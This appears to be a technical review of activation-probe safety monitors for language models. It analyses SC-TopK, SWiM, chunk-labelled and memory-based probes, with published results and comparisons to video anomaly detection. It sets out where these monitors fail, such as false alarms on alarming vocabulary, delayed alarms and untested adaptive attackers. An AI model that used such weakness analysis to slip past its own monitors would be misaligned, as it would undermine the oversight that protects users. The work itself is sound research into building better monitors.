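μ = Σ p_t s_t / Σ p_t

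V = Σ p_t (s_t − μ)² / Σ p_t

The sums run over all windows in the exchange, although He and colleagues sometimes describe the penalty as acting on the selected ones. The complete loss is

L = L_TopK + 0.01 × (1 − y) × V

The factor 1 − y is 0 for harmful exchanges, so SegVar affects only benign ones. He and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. First, keywords most often cause misleading peaks in benign exchanges. Second, a harmful exchange can have real evidence in separate places, such as a request at the start and further details much later, and a penalty on uneven scores would suppress that evidence. In their chemistry tests, extending SegVar to harmful exchanges lowered performance.

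### The alarm still depends on one peak

Top-K pooling and SegVar act only during training. In live use, the monitor computes window scores the same way as SWiM and applies the same EMA, without checking whether eight windows agree. When He and colleagues analyse individual tokens, they count a harmful exchange as missed if its highest smoothed score stays below the threshold, so one peak is enough for an alarm. If SWiM and SC-TopK produced the same logits, they would raise the same alarms, so any advantage of SC-TopK has to come from the weights the probe learned.

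A monitor could also apply Top-K pooling live by storing the eight highest window scores so far and comparing their mean with the threshold. This would need almost no memory. With a threshold of 1.5 and no EMA, it would raise the alarm for text C, the long harmful passage, after 19 harmful tokens instead of 15. But it would still raise a false alarm on text B, the benign run of 12 high tokens, because the eight highest windows all contain most of that run.

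### Eight windows, one word

The formula for S includes a window at every token, so neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. One token with a high logit raises the scores of 16 windows, twice as many as Top-K pooling selects. All eight selected windows can therefore have high scores because of the same word.

The table compares S as published with a version in which the windows don't overlap.

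| Text | Highest 16-token window | Mean of top 8, overlapping windows | Mean of top 8, separate windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: benign, one high token | −3.375 | −3.375 | −3.92 |
| B: benign, 12 high tokens in a row | 3.5 | 3.19 | −3.06 |
| C: harmful, 80 moderately high tokens | 2 | 2 | −0.25 |

With overlapping windows, Top-K pooling gives almost the same scores as the maximum and still ranks B above C. In text B, five windows contain all 12 high tokens, two contain 11 and one contains 10, so averaging these eight windows lowers the score only slightly.

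The two scores are also close in general. Moving a window by one token replaces one logit with another, so if R is the difference between the highest and lowest logits in the text, the window score changes by at most R/16. The seven windows nearest the highest-scoring window are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 tokens away from it. The average score of these eight windows is therefore at most R/8 below the maximum, unless the highest-scoring window is within a few tokens of either end of the text. With logits between −4 and +6, that limit is 1.25.

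The overlap remains at every value of K that He and colleagues tested (4, 8 and 16), because a single token can still fill every place.

This analysis relies on the published equations. The paper doesn't mention a gap between successive windows or a minimum distance between the selected ones, and it doesn't link to code that would show whether the implementation has either.

Separate windows would come much closer to the stated aim. Eight of them cover 128 tokens, so a short run can't fill them all, and the harmful text C now scores highest. The positions of the window boundaries don't matter for these three texts, because the top eight windows always include all the high tokens.

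But separate windows would also weaken training on benign text. With overlapping windows, text B has an S of 3.19, and a training step pushes its highest window down by 0.120, whereas with separate windows S is −3.06 and the push is only 0.006. The loss on B would then be close to zero, even though a live monitor using 16-token means would compute a score of 3.5 and raise an alarm. Overlap therefore undermines the requirement for independent evidence, but it keeps the training loss close to the rule that triggers the alarm.

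Separate windows have a drawback on harmful text too. If the boundaries line up with the passage in text C, only five windows are harmful, and the other three places go to harmless windows that get the same upward push. A shorter passage would leave more places to harmless windows.

### A penalty that ignores order

He and colleagues introduce SegVar because the highest-scoring windows might be far apart, and they write that it favours evidence forming a "coherent and locally smooth span". The formula cannot do this because it uses the windows' scores but not their positions. Shuffling the scores leaves V unchanged, and two isolated high tokens produce the same penalty whether they are 20 or 2,000 tokens apart.

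A penalty on differences between neighbouring windows would depend on the order of the scores. If five separate windows score 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the squared differences between neighbours add up to 2. If they score 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, the squared differences add up to 4. SegVar gives both sequences the same penalty.

The position of a high token can affect V indirectly because each window averages neighbouring tokens, but this effect works against the stated aim. In text B, the 12 high tokens are consecutive and V is about 9.5. If the same tokens are spread evenly, one every 13 tokens, every window contains one or two of them and V falls to about 0.08. SegVar therefore penalises the consecutive tokens more than 100 times as heavily as the scattered ones.

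This may be useful for a monitor that acts on peaks. The run in text B would set off an alarm, while the scattered tokens would not raise any 16-token mean above −2.75. SegVar discourages the pattern in benign text that causes false alarms after smoothing, even though it doesn't reward continuity.

The penalty can't deal with every such pattern, however. A benign text whose windows all score +5 has a V of 0 because its scores are even. Training can also reduce the penalty by raising low scores instead of lowering high ones. Only the Top-K loss pushes benign scores down overall.

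### What could still explain a benefit

He and colleagues report gains over SWiM, and the overlap doesn't rule them out. They attribute the gains from Top-K pooling to spreading credit over several windows, whereas SWiM concentrates it on one. Whether this happens depends on the size of the logits.

SWiM already spreads its weight across several windows in the invented texts. In text B, the eight highest-scoring windows hold 86% of the softmax weight, so SWiM and Top-K pooling train mostly on the same windows. In text C, 65 windows tie for the highest score, and any eight of them hold only 12% of SWiM's weight. Top-K pooling trains on only eight windows, so it spreads the training signal less widely than SWiM does.

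The difference reverses with larger logits. Suppose a text has a run of 16 tokens at +60 and a background of −40. The window that contains the whole run scores 6.25 above its neighbours, and SWiM gives it more than 99% of the weight. Top-K pooling still weights each of the eight windows equally, so it spreads credit over 23 tokens instead of 16. The extra tokens are mostly words next to the run, not evidence from elsewhere in the exchange.

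Top-K pooling may help more with long harmless passages in harmful exchanges. In the earlier example with 2,905 harmless windows at −4 and 80 harmful ones at 2, the harmless windows account for about three quarters of SWiM's loss of 0.45. Top-K pooling leaves them out, which lowers the loss to 0.13. The difference is even greater at the start of training, when all scores are close to 0. Training with SWiM then gives all 2,985 windows similar weights and raises the harmless scores along with the harmful ones, while training with Top-K pooling raises the scores of only eight windows. But the choice of those eight is nearly arbitrary at that stage and may miss the harmful passage.

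SegVar could help by continuing to act on benign examples that the probe already classifies correctly. For example, in a benign exchange of 3,000 tokens that contains text B's run of 12 high tokens, the Top-K loss at first pushes the highest window down by 0.120, and SegVar adds only 0.0004. If training lowers every logit in the exchange by 7, the push from the Top-K loss shrinks to 0.0027 and the push from SegVar grows to 0.0034, so SegVar then does more to flatten the remaining peak.

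Lowering benign peaks helps even when they are already negative, because it allows a lower threshold at the same false positive rate. He et al. found that window scores varied less with SC-TopK than with SWiM, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show that keywords caused the remaining peaks.

### Earlier versions in video surveillance

Researchers in video surveillance faced a similar problem several years earlier. They had labels for whole videos but wanted to find the moments when something unusual happened. Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018), in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, divided each video into segments that didn't overlap and trained a network to give every segment a score f. Their loss compares the highest score in an anomalous video with the highest in a normal one:

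max(0, 1 − highest anomalous score + highest normal score)

To this they added two penalties on the anomalous video:

λ₁ Σ (f_i − f_(i+1))² + λ₂ Σ f_i

The first discourages jumps in score between neighbouring segments, so unlike SegVar it is sensitive to their order. The second keeps most scores low, since an incident usually occupies only a small part of a video. Sultani and colleagues apply both to the anomalous videos, which is the opposite of what He and colleagues do. A robbery is usually one continuous event, but a harmful conversation may return to its subject after a long digression.

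Other video methods build continuity into the items they compare. *MIST* (2021) treats each group of consecutive clips as one instance and takes the maximum over these groups. *Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection Based on Cross-Batch Clustering Guidance* (2022) describes an earlier method that selects the sequence with the highest total score instead of the highest single instance. SWiM's 16-token windows already group consecutive tokens in a similar way, so they provide more continuity than SegVar does.

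The closest precedent is *Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection via Center-guided Discriminative Learning* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2021), which splits videos into separate 16-frame clips and trains on the highest-scoring quarter of them. For normal videos only, it adds a "center loss", the variance of the clip scores around their mean. SegVar is a weighted version of this penalty, computed on logits instead of probabilities. The center loss also ignores the order of the clips, and Wan and colleagues leave the relations between clips over time to future work.

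They tested the parts of their loss on 199 surveillance videos, with a fixed threshold of 0.5 for false alarms.

| Training loss | AUROC | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One loss on the average of the top clips | 86.50% | 0.93% |
| Separate losses for the top clips | 89.10% | 0.21% |
| Separate losses plus variance penalty | 91.24% | 0.10% |

The variance penalty halved the false alarm rate, but most of the reduction came from giving each selected clip its own loss. The increase in AUROC suggests that the network ranked frames better rather than just lowering every score. Like the weakest version, SC-TopK averages the selected scores before computing the loss.

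Separate losses would also solve the problem with benign text B when the windows don't overlap. The high window would get a push of σ(3.5)/8, or 0.121, instead of 0.006, because the seven low windows would no longer offset it. Surveillance footage is only an analogy for text, and the comparison covers a single dataset, but the same change would be simple to test on SC-TopK. *Audio-Visual Dataset and Method for Anomaly Detection in Traffic Videos* (2023) later reused both of Wan and colleagues' losses.

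The number of selected clips depends on how long the events last. *Weakly-supervised Video Anomaly Detection with Robust Temporal Feature Magnitude Learning* (Tian, Pang and colleagues, 2021) analyses a method that averages the k strongest snippets of each video, with strength measured by the magnitude of a snippet's feature vector. The paper shows that if abnormal snippets are stronger on average, the expected gap between abnormal and normal videos doesn't shrink as k grows up to the number of abnormal snippets. With a very large k, the gap disappears because normal snippets dominate both averages. Tian and colleagues use three of the 32 snippets in each video, and adopt Sultani and colleagues' penalties on the total score and on differences between neighbouring scores.

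Eight overlapping text windows don't provide the same benefit as eight separate snippets because they share most of their tokens. Requiring a quarter of the windows to agree, the proportion Wan and colleagues used, could also miss short harmful passages. In a 3,000-token exchange, about 750 windows would have to agree, but an 80-token harmful passage touches only 95.

*Locality-aware Attention Network with Discriminative Dynamics Learning for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2022) averages roughly the top sixteenth of the scores in an abnormal video but takes only the highest score in a normal one. For a safety probe, this would require broad evidence in harmful examples while still penalising any peak in a benign example that could trigger the alarm. By contrast, He and colleagues average the same number of top scores, K, for both kinds of example.

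Some video work still uses the maximum score instead of averaging several high scores. *Weakly-Supervised Spatiotemporal Anomaly Detection* (2026) trains by comparing the highest score in an anomalous video with the highest in a normal one, on the grounds that a normal video's highest score is probably a false positive.

### A different solution in sound detection

Sound detection offers a way to even out scores without a separate penalty. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the best rule for locating sounds was linear softmax, which weights each moment's probability y_i by that same probability:

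y = Σ y_i² / Σ y_i

In a recording that contains the sound, training raises probabilities that are above y/2 and lowers those below it, so moments without the sound don't get the recording's label. In a recording without the sound, training pushes all probabilities towards y/2. Since y is an average of these probabilities, they gradually fall towards 0. This flattens peaks, much as SegVar is meant to do in benign text.

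On one-second segments, linear softmax reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 43.7%, compared with 35.4% for the maximum and 41.3% for the mean. It made 2,187 false detections, a total between theirs. *Power pooling* (2020) replaces the fixed cutoff of y/2 with one the network learns for each type of sound, and reports better results than the other pooling rules on two datasets. A learned cutoff could also suit safety probes, since harmful content may range from a one-sentence insult to a laboratory procedure several pages long.

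## What the agreement method gained and where it failed

SC-TopK trains a probe on the average of its eight highest window scores and penalises uneven scores in benign text. He et al. found that SC-TopK did much better than SWiM on biology, slightly better on chemistry and about the same on general high-stakes conversations.

### Models, data and baselines

Most of the experiments use three open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The baselines include SWiM and probes that use a mean, a softmax-weighted mean, an attention-weighted mean, or the rolling-window attention rule of Kramár and colleagues. No experiment includes attackers who adapt their prompts to the probe.

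He and colleagues also turned each language model into a classifier that takes a written policy and a complete exchange and outputs yes or no. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. On Llama, the classifier has about 90 million added weights, compared with 262,000 weights in the probe. Fine-tuning the whole model gave worse results.

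The two biology test sets are Bio-Conv, an in-house collection of conversations, and RT&WC, which contains text in English and other languages. Each published biology score is the plain average of the scores on the two sets.

The chemistry training data are synthetic. A language model split a policy on chemical weapons into separate rules, and He and colleagues combined each rule with an expert or amateur persona and a situation such as role play. For each combination, they generated one harmful question and one legitimate question on a related topic. The test set has 895 harmful questions and seven sets of benign ones, including university exam questions and real chemistry questions from WildChat.

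For general conversations, He et al. reused McKenzie et al.'s data, which has 9,908 training examples and six test sets. The labels record whether the stakes are high, so a worried user's question about chest pain is labeled positive even though nobody means any harm.

### A large gain on biology

On Llama, SC-TopK raised log-space AUROC in biology from 65.35% to 82.15%. The ablation, which adds the method's two parts one at a time, shows that most of the gain came from Top-K pooling.

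| Training method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWiM | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 |
| SWiM with SegVar | 68.99 | 63.20 | 72.81 |
| Top-K pooling | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 |
| Top-K pooling with SegVar (SC-TopK) | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 |

Top-K pooling accounts for 13.5 of the 16.8 points gained on Llama, and SegVar accounts for the other 3.3. SegVar adds a similar 3.6 points to SWiM, so its benefit hardly depends on the pooling rule.

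He and colleagues also report a 35.55% improvement in the TPR at 1% FPR, which could be a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. They write the log-space gain as a percentage too, although it is a difference in percentage points (the relative gain would be 25.7%). If SC-TopK caught 80% of harmful exchanges, for example, SWiM would have caught 59% if the gain is relative and 44% if it is in percentage points. A relative gain fits the log-space scores somewhat better, because 1% is the midpoint of the logarithmic axis and the TPR there is usually close to the average over the whole axis.

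Most of SC-TopK's gain over SWiM comes from Bio-Conv. On Qwen3, SC-TopK scored 94.07% on RT&WC, compared with 86.66% for SWiM. The published averages imply that on Bio-Conv it scored about 67%, compared with about 35% for SWiM. The gains were even more uneven on Gemma, at 1.1 points on RT&WC and about 27 on Bio-Conv. Some older rules did better than SC-TopK on RT&WC, with the mean probe slightly ahead on Qwen3 and both the mean and rolling-window attention probes ahead on Gemma.

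The softmax probe's results complicate the explanation that Top-K pooling does better because it spreads credit over several windows. The probe uses a temperature of 1 on single tokens, so it can concentrate credit at least as strongly as SWiM. Yet on Gemma it reached 73.14% on Bio-Conv, close to SC-TopK's 73.99% and far above the roughly 47% implied for SWiM. On Llama it was also the strongest baseline on Bio-Conv, with 53.53% compared with SC-TopK's 68.29%.

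Softmax pooling and Top-K pooling also both turn an exchange into one score with one loss, whereas SWiM adds up separate losses over many harmless windows. SWiM's weak results on Bio-Conv may therefore come more from long harmless passages than from alarming words. The comparison isn't clean, because the softmax probe is scored on the complete exchange and SWiM on the peak of a running average. A single score also isn't enough by itself, since the rolling-window attention probe, which trains on a hard maximum over windows, reached only 19.58% on Llama, where guessing would give about 2%.

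On biology with Llama, SC-TopK practically matched the fine-tuned classifier's 82.40% while using far fewer trained weights. It can also score text as the text arrives.

### Smaller gains on chemistry

In the chemistry ablation, SC-TopK beat SWiM by 2.8 points on Llama, 2.8 on Qwen3 and 1.7 on Gemma. SegVar contributed 0.5 to 0.7 points of this.

| Training method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
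| SWiM | 78.93 ± 1.06 | 73.45 ± 0.96 | 76.41 ± 0.23 |
| Top-K pooling | 80.96 ± 2.83 | 75.52 ± 0.94 | 77.60 ± 1.16 |
| Top-K pooling with SegVar | 81.68 ± 2.56 | 76.22 ± 0.32 | 78.14 ± 0.90 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. On Llama, the deviation for Top-K pooling is larger than its gain over SWiM, so that gain could be partly luck. SegVar's contribution is small compared with the spread on all three models. Still, the results went in the same direction on all three, and SC-TopK also beat SWiM by 3.6 points on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and by 3.5 on the 32-billion version. Moving from the 8-billion to the 32-billion model raised SWiM's score by 3.6 points, about as much as the new training method did.

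The paper's two sets of chemistry figures don't match. SC-TopK scores 76.33% on Llama in the main comparison and 81.68% in the ablation. The gains over SWiM also differ; in the main comparison they are 4.0, 7.9 and 1.6 points. The ablation figures match the plain average of separate scores on the seven benign test sets. The main figures may come from a different type of activation, or from ranking the harmful questions against all the benign ones at once, which would give the hardest benign set more influence at low false positive rates.

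SC-TopK beats the fine-tuned classifier's 66.39% by about 10 points in the main comparison. It seems odd for a linear probe to beat a classifier built from the same model by so much, particularly when the two tied on biology. One possible reason is that the classifier overfitted the synthetic training questions and did poorly on exam questions and real users' prompts. He et al. did not test this.

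The separate test sets show where the chemistry gain came from. Each entry is the change in log-space AUROC, in points, when SC-TopK replaces SWiM.

| Benign test set | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, chemistry questions | +4.1 | +8.2 | +4.4 |
| WildChat, other questions | +3.9 | +6.4 | +0.5 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | +5.5 | +4.1 | +0.6 |
| MMLU, school and college exams | 0.0 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
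| ChemPile, chemistry across subfields | −1.0 | −1.3 | −2.5 |
| Ether0, chemical reasoning | +0.5 | +0.9 | +5.4 |
| SMolInstruct, molecule design | +6.2 | +0.8 | +3.1 |

The gain on real users' chemistry questions is larger than the average gain, and it matters more to a live service than a gain on exam questions. SC-TopK still reached only 68% to 77% on these questions. The molecule design set counts for a seventh of the average but deserves little weight. It has only 50 prompts, so a single false alarm is an FPR of 2%, and the score depends mostly on the one or two highest-scoring benign prompts.

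### Little or no gain on general conversations

Averaging the six published scores for each rule on the general data gives these results.

| Rule | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-weighted mean | 69.7 | 69.6 | 72.3 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | 67.7 | 68.4 | 69.2 |
| Mean | 67.1 | 68.3 | 70.8 |
| SC-TopK | 66.5 | 67.2 | 67.9 |
| SWiM | 65.9 | 65.7 | 68.2 |

SC-TopK beat SWiM by 0.6 points on Llama and 1.5 on Qwen3, but lost to it by 0.3 on Gemma. All three rules that weigh the whole text beat SC-TopK on every model, much as McKenzie and colleagues found for maximum-based rules on the same data. The fine-tuned classifier did better still on Llama, at 74.0%.

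Some differences on individual sets were larger than these averages. SC-TopK scored 5 to 6 points lower than SWiM on a set of medical notes with all three models. On ToolACE, another of the six sets, it scored nearly 5 points higher with Llama and Qwen3 but no higher with Gemma.

SC-TopK has the highest ordinary AUROC on the general data for all three models, by at most 0.3 points. The log-space ranking is more useful for a monitor that interrupts users.

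### Innocent prompts with alarming words

The most direct test of the keyword problem is a set of 448 harmless prompts. He et al. took about 64 terms, such as the names of dangerous pathogens and toxins, from the written policy behind an earlier Anthropic classifier. They combined each term with 12 everyday settings, including crossword clues, typo corrections, translations and questions about word origins. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a prompt for each combination. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how suspicious each prompt looked, and only those with the lowest rating stayed in the set.

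Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary biology tests. SC-TopK beat SWiM on them by 1.53 AUROC points on Llama and 2.66 on Qwen3, but another method beat SC-TopK on both models.

Those gains are small, but they are two to four times as large as SC-TopK's AUROC gains on the ordinary biology tests, which were 0.81 points on Llama and 0.70 on Qwen3. This is the best evidence that the method helps with alarming words in particular. But a developer can't work out from an AUROC gain how many of the 448 prompts would set off an alarm at a realistic threshold.

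The filtering also makes the test easier than real traffic. Combining 64 terms with 12 settings gives 768 prompts, and the filter removed the roughly 320 that another language model found at least slightly suspicious. A working virologist's questions would often be removed for the same reason.

The method may also help least on short prompts. A 24-token prompt has only nine 16-token windows, and a word near the middle falls in all nine.

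The fine-tuned classifier, which takes no maximum, dropped by a comparable amount, but this doesn't rule out the maximum as a cause of the probe's errors. Innocent prompts full of pathogen names are harder for any detector, and a classifier can learn its own shortcut from the training data. The results are consistent with the idea that detectors learn to associate certain words with harm during training, and that the aggregation rule then somewhat increases or reduces the effect of that mistake.

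*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* tested whether detectors can tell if a case breaks a stated rule, and found a related mistake in detectors that don't take a maximum over tokens. Deleting the rule or replacing it with an unrelated one left the accuracy of the guard models and the study's own probe unchanged. The probe reads a single token, so a maximum over tokens can't explain its result. One guard model correctly cited the position of the relevant clause 91–95% of the time, but replacing that clause with a permissive one barely changed its verdicts. The detectors had learned what violations usually look like. The equivalent in weapons monitoring would be a detector that has learned what dangerous biology usually sounds like.

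"Keyword" may also be too narrow a name for what sets off these probes. When He and colleagues trained SC-TopK only on English text, it reached an AUROC of 99.66% on other languages, compared with 99.74% after training on all the languages. The probe must be responding to something that survives translation, probably the concept behind a word, so a novel that mentions Ebola could set off the same false alarm in French.

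### How sensitive the method is to its settings

Averaging eight windows worked better than averaging four or 16. He et al. think 16 is too many because weak or irrelevant windows start to dilute the evidence. But by their published formula, 16 neighbouring windows cover only 31 tokens, about 1% of a typical CBRN exchange in their data. Dilution is a convincing explanation only if the highest-scoring windows lie in different parts of the exchange or the harmful passages are very short.

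The weight on SegVar and the temperature inside it mattered less. Performance improved as the weight rose and was best at 0.01, the value used in the main experiments. The best temperature was 2, and performance declined modestly above and below it.

He and colleagues measured all of these effects on the biology and chemistry test sets. If they used those results to choose their settings, the reported gains are somewhat optimistic, particularly since they kept SWiM's temperature at 1, the value from Cunningham and colleagues. Tuning both methods on separate validation data would be fairer. Tuning is unlikely to account for a 30-point difference on Bio-Conv, but it could matter for a 2-point difference in chemistry.

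Applying SegVar to harmful examples as well as benign ones removed its benefit. With Top-K pooling, the chemistry score on Llama fell from 81.68% to 80.95%, the same as without any penalty, and on Qwen3 and Gemma it fell below the score without the penalty. The rolling-window attention probe on Gemma dropped the most, from 72.41% without the penalty to 67.85% with it applied to all examples. These results support applying the penalty only to benign examples.

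The extra penalty further reduced the variance of the scores, with the largest drop for harmful exchanges. But detection got worse, so smoother scores are not an improvement in themselves.

### Reading attention and MLP outputs

A developer can also change which activations the probe uses. In chemistry, using MLP outputs instead of the residual stream added 6.6 to 12 points, more than SC-TopK gained over SWiM on any of the three models in the ablation.

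In biology, the best choice varied by model. Attention outputs were best on Llama and Gemma, 1.5 and 2.4 points ahead of the residual stream. MLP outputs were best on Qwen3, by 3.6 points. A developer who chose MLP outputs for Llama because of the chemistry results would lose about 2 points in biology compared with the residual stream.

It is unclear why the residual stream does so badly, since the probes read every layer at once. A linear probe can use its weights to subtract one layer's residual stream from the next, which gives the sum of what the attention and MLP blocks added in between. It can't always separate the attention part from the MLP part. Some of the advantage of block outputs may come from easier training rather than extra information. If so, rescaling the residual stream or training for longer might reduce the difference.

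The advantage did not appear in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, where attention outputs raised AUROC by 0.004 over the residual stream, which was not statistically significant, and MLP outputs lowered it by 0.001. That study used a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, and a simple probe that needs no gradient training. If the large gains in chemistry come from easier training, such a probe should show little difference. But the tasks also differ, so the comparison can't confirm that explanation.

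### Plague games and expert conversations

He and colleagues show two failures involving requests from players of *Plague Inc.*, a video game in which the player develops a disease and tries to infect the world. The players wanted advice on progressing in the game, but most of the probes flagged their requests.

Requiring agreement between windows can't prevent false alarms when an entire benign question sounds dangerous. A question about spreading a disease in a game may sound dangerous throughout, so all the windows get similarly high scores and SegVar has little to penalise. The question is innocent because it concerns a game, which may have been mentioned many sentences earlier. The probe has to learn to use that mention, most likely from benign examples about games.

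He et al. report that SC-TopK also performs worse on professional conversations full of technical terms, especially in long exchanges with many turns, where sustained technical discussion can resemble planning an attack. They suggest, but did not test, combining evidence from separate passages with the structure of the whole conversation, and using smoothing that accounts for the probe's uncertainty.

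The method does work on some technical text. He et al. show four benign biology examples that SC-TopK classified correctly while baseline probes raised false alarms. One describes robots that handle bacterial suspensions, and another asks how to grow and store cells without losing their tolerance to stress. Because these examples were selected, they don't show how common this behaviour is. An FPR measured on a large sample of conversations between working scientists would be much more informative, and neither the 448 innocent prompts nor the exam questions can replace it.

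### Evidence from other groups

No independent group appears to have published a replication or direct critique of SC-TopK between April and early December 2026. The large biology result therefore depends on one set of experiments, and mostly on one in-house test set.

In later work, Alfano and colleagues instead kept the residual stream and a softmax-weighted loss for their cyber probe, and did not test Top-K pooling. They tried temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, all lower than SWiM's and so closer to a hard maximum. Based on validation data, they chose 0.1 with no score smoothing for their final probe. At that temperature, a token whose logit is one higher than its neighbour's gets about 22,000 times the weight. Their training labels cover short parts of a conversation rather than a whole exchange, so less harmless text is labelled harmful, and a concentrated loss may do less damage.

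A maximum can also be the better choice when the evidence sits in a few tokens, as it may when a long answer contains one wrong date or name. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested probes for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Taking the maximum of each learned feature across tokens beat taking the mean in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 1.5 to 2.1 AUC points on average across four question-answering benchmarks. The two versions had the same architecture and tuning budget, so the pooling rule is the likely cause of the difference.

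## Finer labels, harder benign examples and probes with memory

Changing the pooling rule still leaves one label for each whole exchange. For Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, Alfano and colleagues instead labelled individual chunks of each session and gave the probe a memory of earlier tokens.

### Labels for parts of a session

The training data are recorded sessions of AI agents that write code, run commands and use other tools. Half of the sessions are longer than 18,600 tokens. A language model splits each session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. For each chunk, it then works through a fixed set of questions about the company's cyber policy, using the session up to that point as context. If an answer is uncertain, the model moves on to more specific questions or follows both possible answers. A chunk gets a label only if every path leads to the same verdict.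 Unlabelled chunks stay in the training text as context but don't directly affect the loss.

Chunks are deliberately longer than a single command. An agent often reasons about a harmful command before running it. If only the command were labelled harmful, training would penalise an alarm during the reasoning. A chunk can contain both the reasoning and the command, so an early alarm counts as correct.

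Within each chunk, the loss is softmax-weighted at a temperature of 0.1, so it depends almost entirely on the highest logit. Alfano and colleagues call the limiting case, where it depends only on that logit, the chunk-max loss.

Labeling each chunk keeps the maximum but limits where the high score can come from. When a harmful session has only one label, the high score that training rewards can come from the name of a hacking tool in a harmless step. Chunk labels mark that step as benign, so training pushes the name's score down. Each partly harmful session therefore provides hard negatives, often with the same topic and vocabulary as the attack.

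A chunk can still be long enough for one word to determine the score. The training set has 2.1 billion tokens and about 1.04 million labelled chunks, so a labelled chunk averages at most about 2,000 tokens. The weapons exchanges in He and colleagues' data average about 3,000 tokens. Chunk labels are much finer than session labels but may be only slightly finer than one label per exchange.

### Better timing, but not fewer interrupted sessions

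To isolate the effect of the labels, Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of probes with the same design, starting weights and training schedule. One probe in each pair learned from chunk labels and the other from a single label per session. The table gives the range of scores over three learning rates. Each score is based on the area under the ROC curve up to a 10% false positive rate, and guessing scores 0.5.

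| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful assistance | Ranking whole sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk | 0.889–0.900 | 0.843–0.863 | 0.939–0.947 |
| Session | 0.596–0.654 | 0.614–0.624 | 0.950–0.960 |

Chunk labels made the probe far better at locating harm, but the probe ranked whole sessions slightly better with session labels at every learning rate. Session ranking is the most important measure for a monitor that ends a session at the first alarm. Session labels may help here because they train the probe directly on the highest scores in the session, which are the ones that set off the alarm. Chunk labels are more useful if an alarm only steers the model briefly and the session then continues.

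The final probe still often raises its first alarm late. At the setting that flags at most 5% of benign validation sessions, the first alarm came during the first harmful chunk in 1,586 of 2,828 harmful sessions, earlier in 279 and later in 795. The probe raised no alarm in the remaining 168.

At the same setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful test chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text. The probe also flagged more benign chunks, 10.8% compared with 7.2%. Its more permissive setting doesn't explain the entire lead, because the probe was also more accurate over the whole range up to a 10% false positive rate, at 0.884 compared with 0.781. On whole sessions the difference was small, with the probe catching 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 catching 92.6%.

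The probe also had an advantage because the same procedure labelled the training and test data, so the probe could learn patterns specific to that procedure. Kimi K3 had only the written policy and one call per chunk.

The 10.8% figure overstates the risk to innocent users. The probe flagged 21.0% of benign chunks in sessions that also contained harm, but only 0.80% in entirely benign sessions. These rates imply that about 96% of the flagged benign chunks came from sessions with harm elsewhere. Alfano and colleagues inspected flagged chunks from those sessions and found that many seemed harmful, so some of these apparent false alarms are probably labelling errors.

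Their closest test of alarming vocabulary uses 750 harmless cybersecurity requests from Meta's CyberSecEval, written to reveal models that refuse too much. The probe flagged 43 of them and Kimi K3 flagged 22, but the probe also caught slightly more of the harmful requests in the test (78.7% compared with 75.5%). At a stricter setting, the probe flagged 15 harmless requests and Kimi K3 flagged one, and the probe still caught more harmful requests. At false positive rates up to 10%, the two were about equally accurate overall. The probe's large advantage in locating harm within sessions therefore did not carry over to isolated requests.

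### What a memory can add

The probe's memory is a minGRU, a small recurrent network that updates a list of 128 numbers at every token. In its basic form, each number m changes by

m_t = (1 − g_t)m_(t−1) + g_t c_t

where the gate g_t lies between 0 and 1, and c_t is a proposed new value. Both depend on the current token's activation. This is the same formula as an exponential moving average, except that the weight of the newest token is learned and can differ for every token and every number. The logit is a weighted sum of the 128 numbers plus a constant.

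A memory like this could help with the *Plague Inc.* questions that set off He and colleagues' probes. Suppose the word "game" sets one number in the memory to −6, and later words barely change it because its gate stays almost closed. If disease names then raise another number to +5, and both count equally, the logit is −1 and there is no alarm. A fixed average that gives each new token a weight of 0.1 would retain only 0.5% of the contribution from "game" after 50 tokens. The probe with memory learns to retain it only if its training data include harmless examples that combine games and diseases. The same mechanism can keep a score high after a harmful passage has ended, which may explain some of the flagged benign chunks in harmful sessions.

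Alfano and colleagues compared the minGRU with a small neural network that scores each token separately. The minGRU identified harmful chunks better (0.884 compared with 0.835) and ranked sessions slightly better (0.950 compared with 0.939). The two probes read different layers, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

False alarms improved much less. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens, the probe with memory flagged 18 and the one without flagged 21. On the isolated CyberSecEval requests, the area measure was nearly the same, at 0.867 and 0.866. Memory can't add much when the whole text is one short request and the activations already carry its context.

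The benefit also depends on the amount of training data. The two designs performed about equally with 10,000 chunks, and the minGRU did better only with more. Its accuracy was still improving at a million chunks.

These experiments provide little evidence about smoothing. Alfano and colleagues tried 108 combinations of settings for each of six designs, but the only smoothing options were none and a four-token average. No smoothing did best in validation for four designs, including the one that scored each token separately, and the four-token average did best for the other two. They didn't report the effect of changing only the smoothing or only the loss temperature, and they didn't test a 16-token average like SWiM's.

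### Training a memory for live alarms

*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that a memory trained only on final judgements can perform badly as a live monitor. Kelp, from Alibaba, has about 20 million trainable parameters and needs only one label per reply. Unlike the gates of a minGRU, its gates also depend on the current contents of the memory, so the same word can have a different effect depending on the text before it. The memory starts with a summary of the user's prompt.

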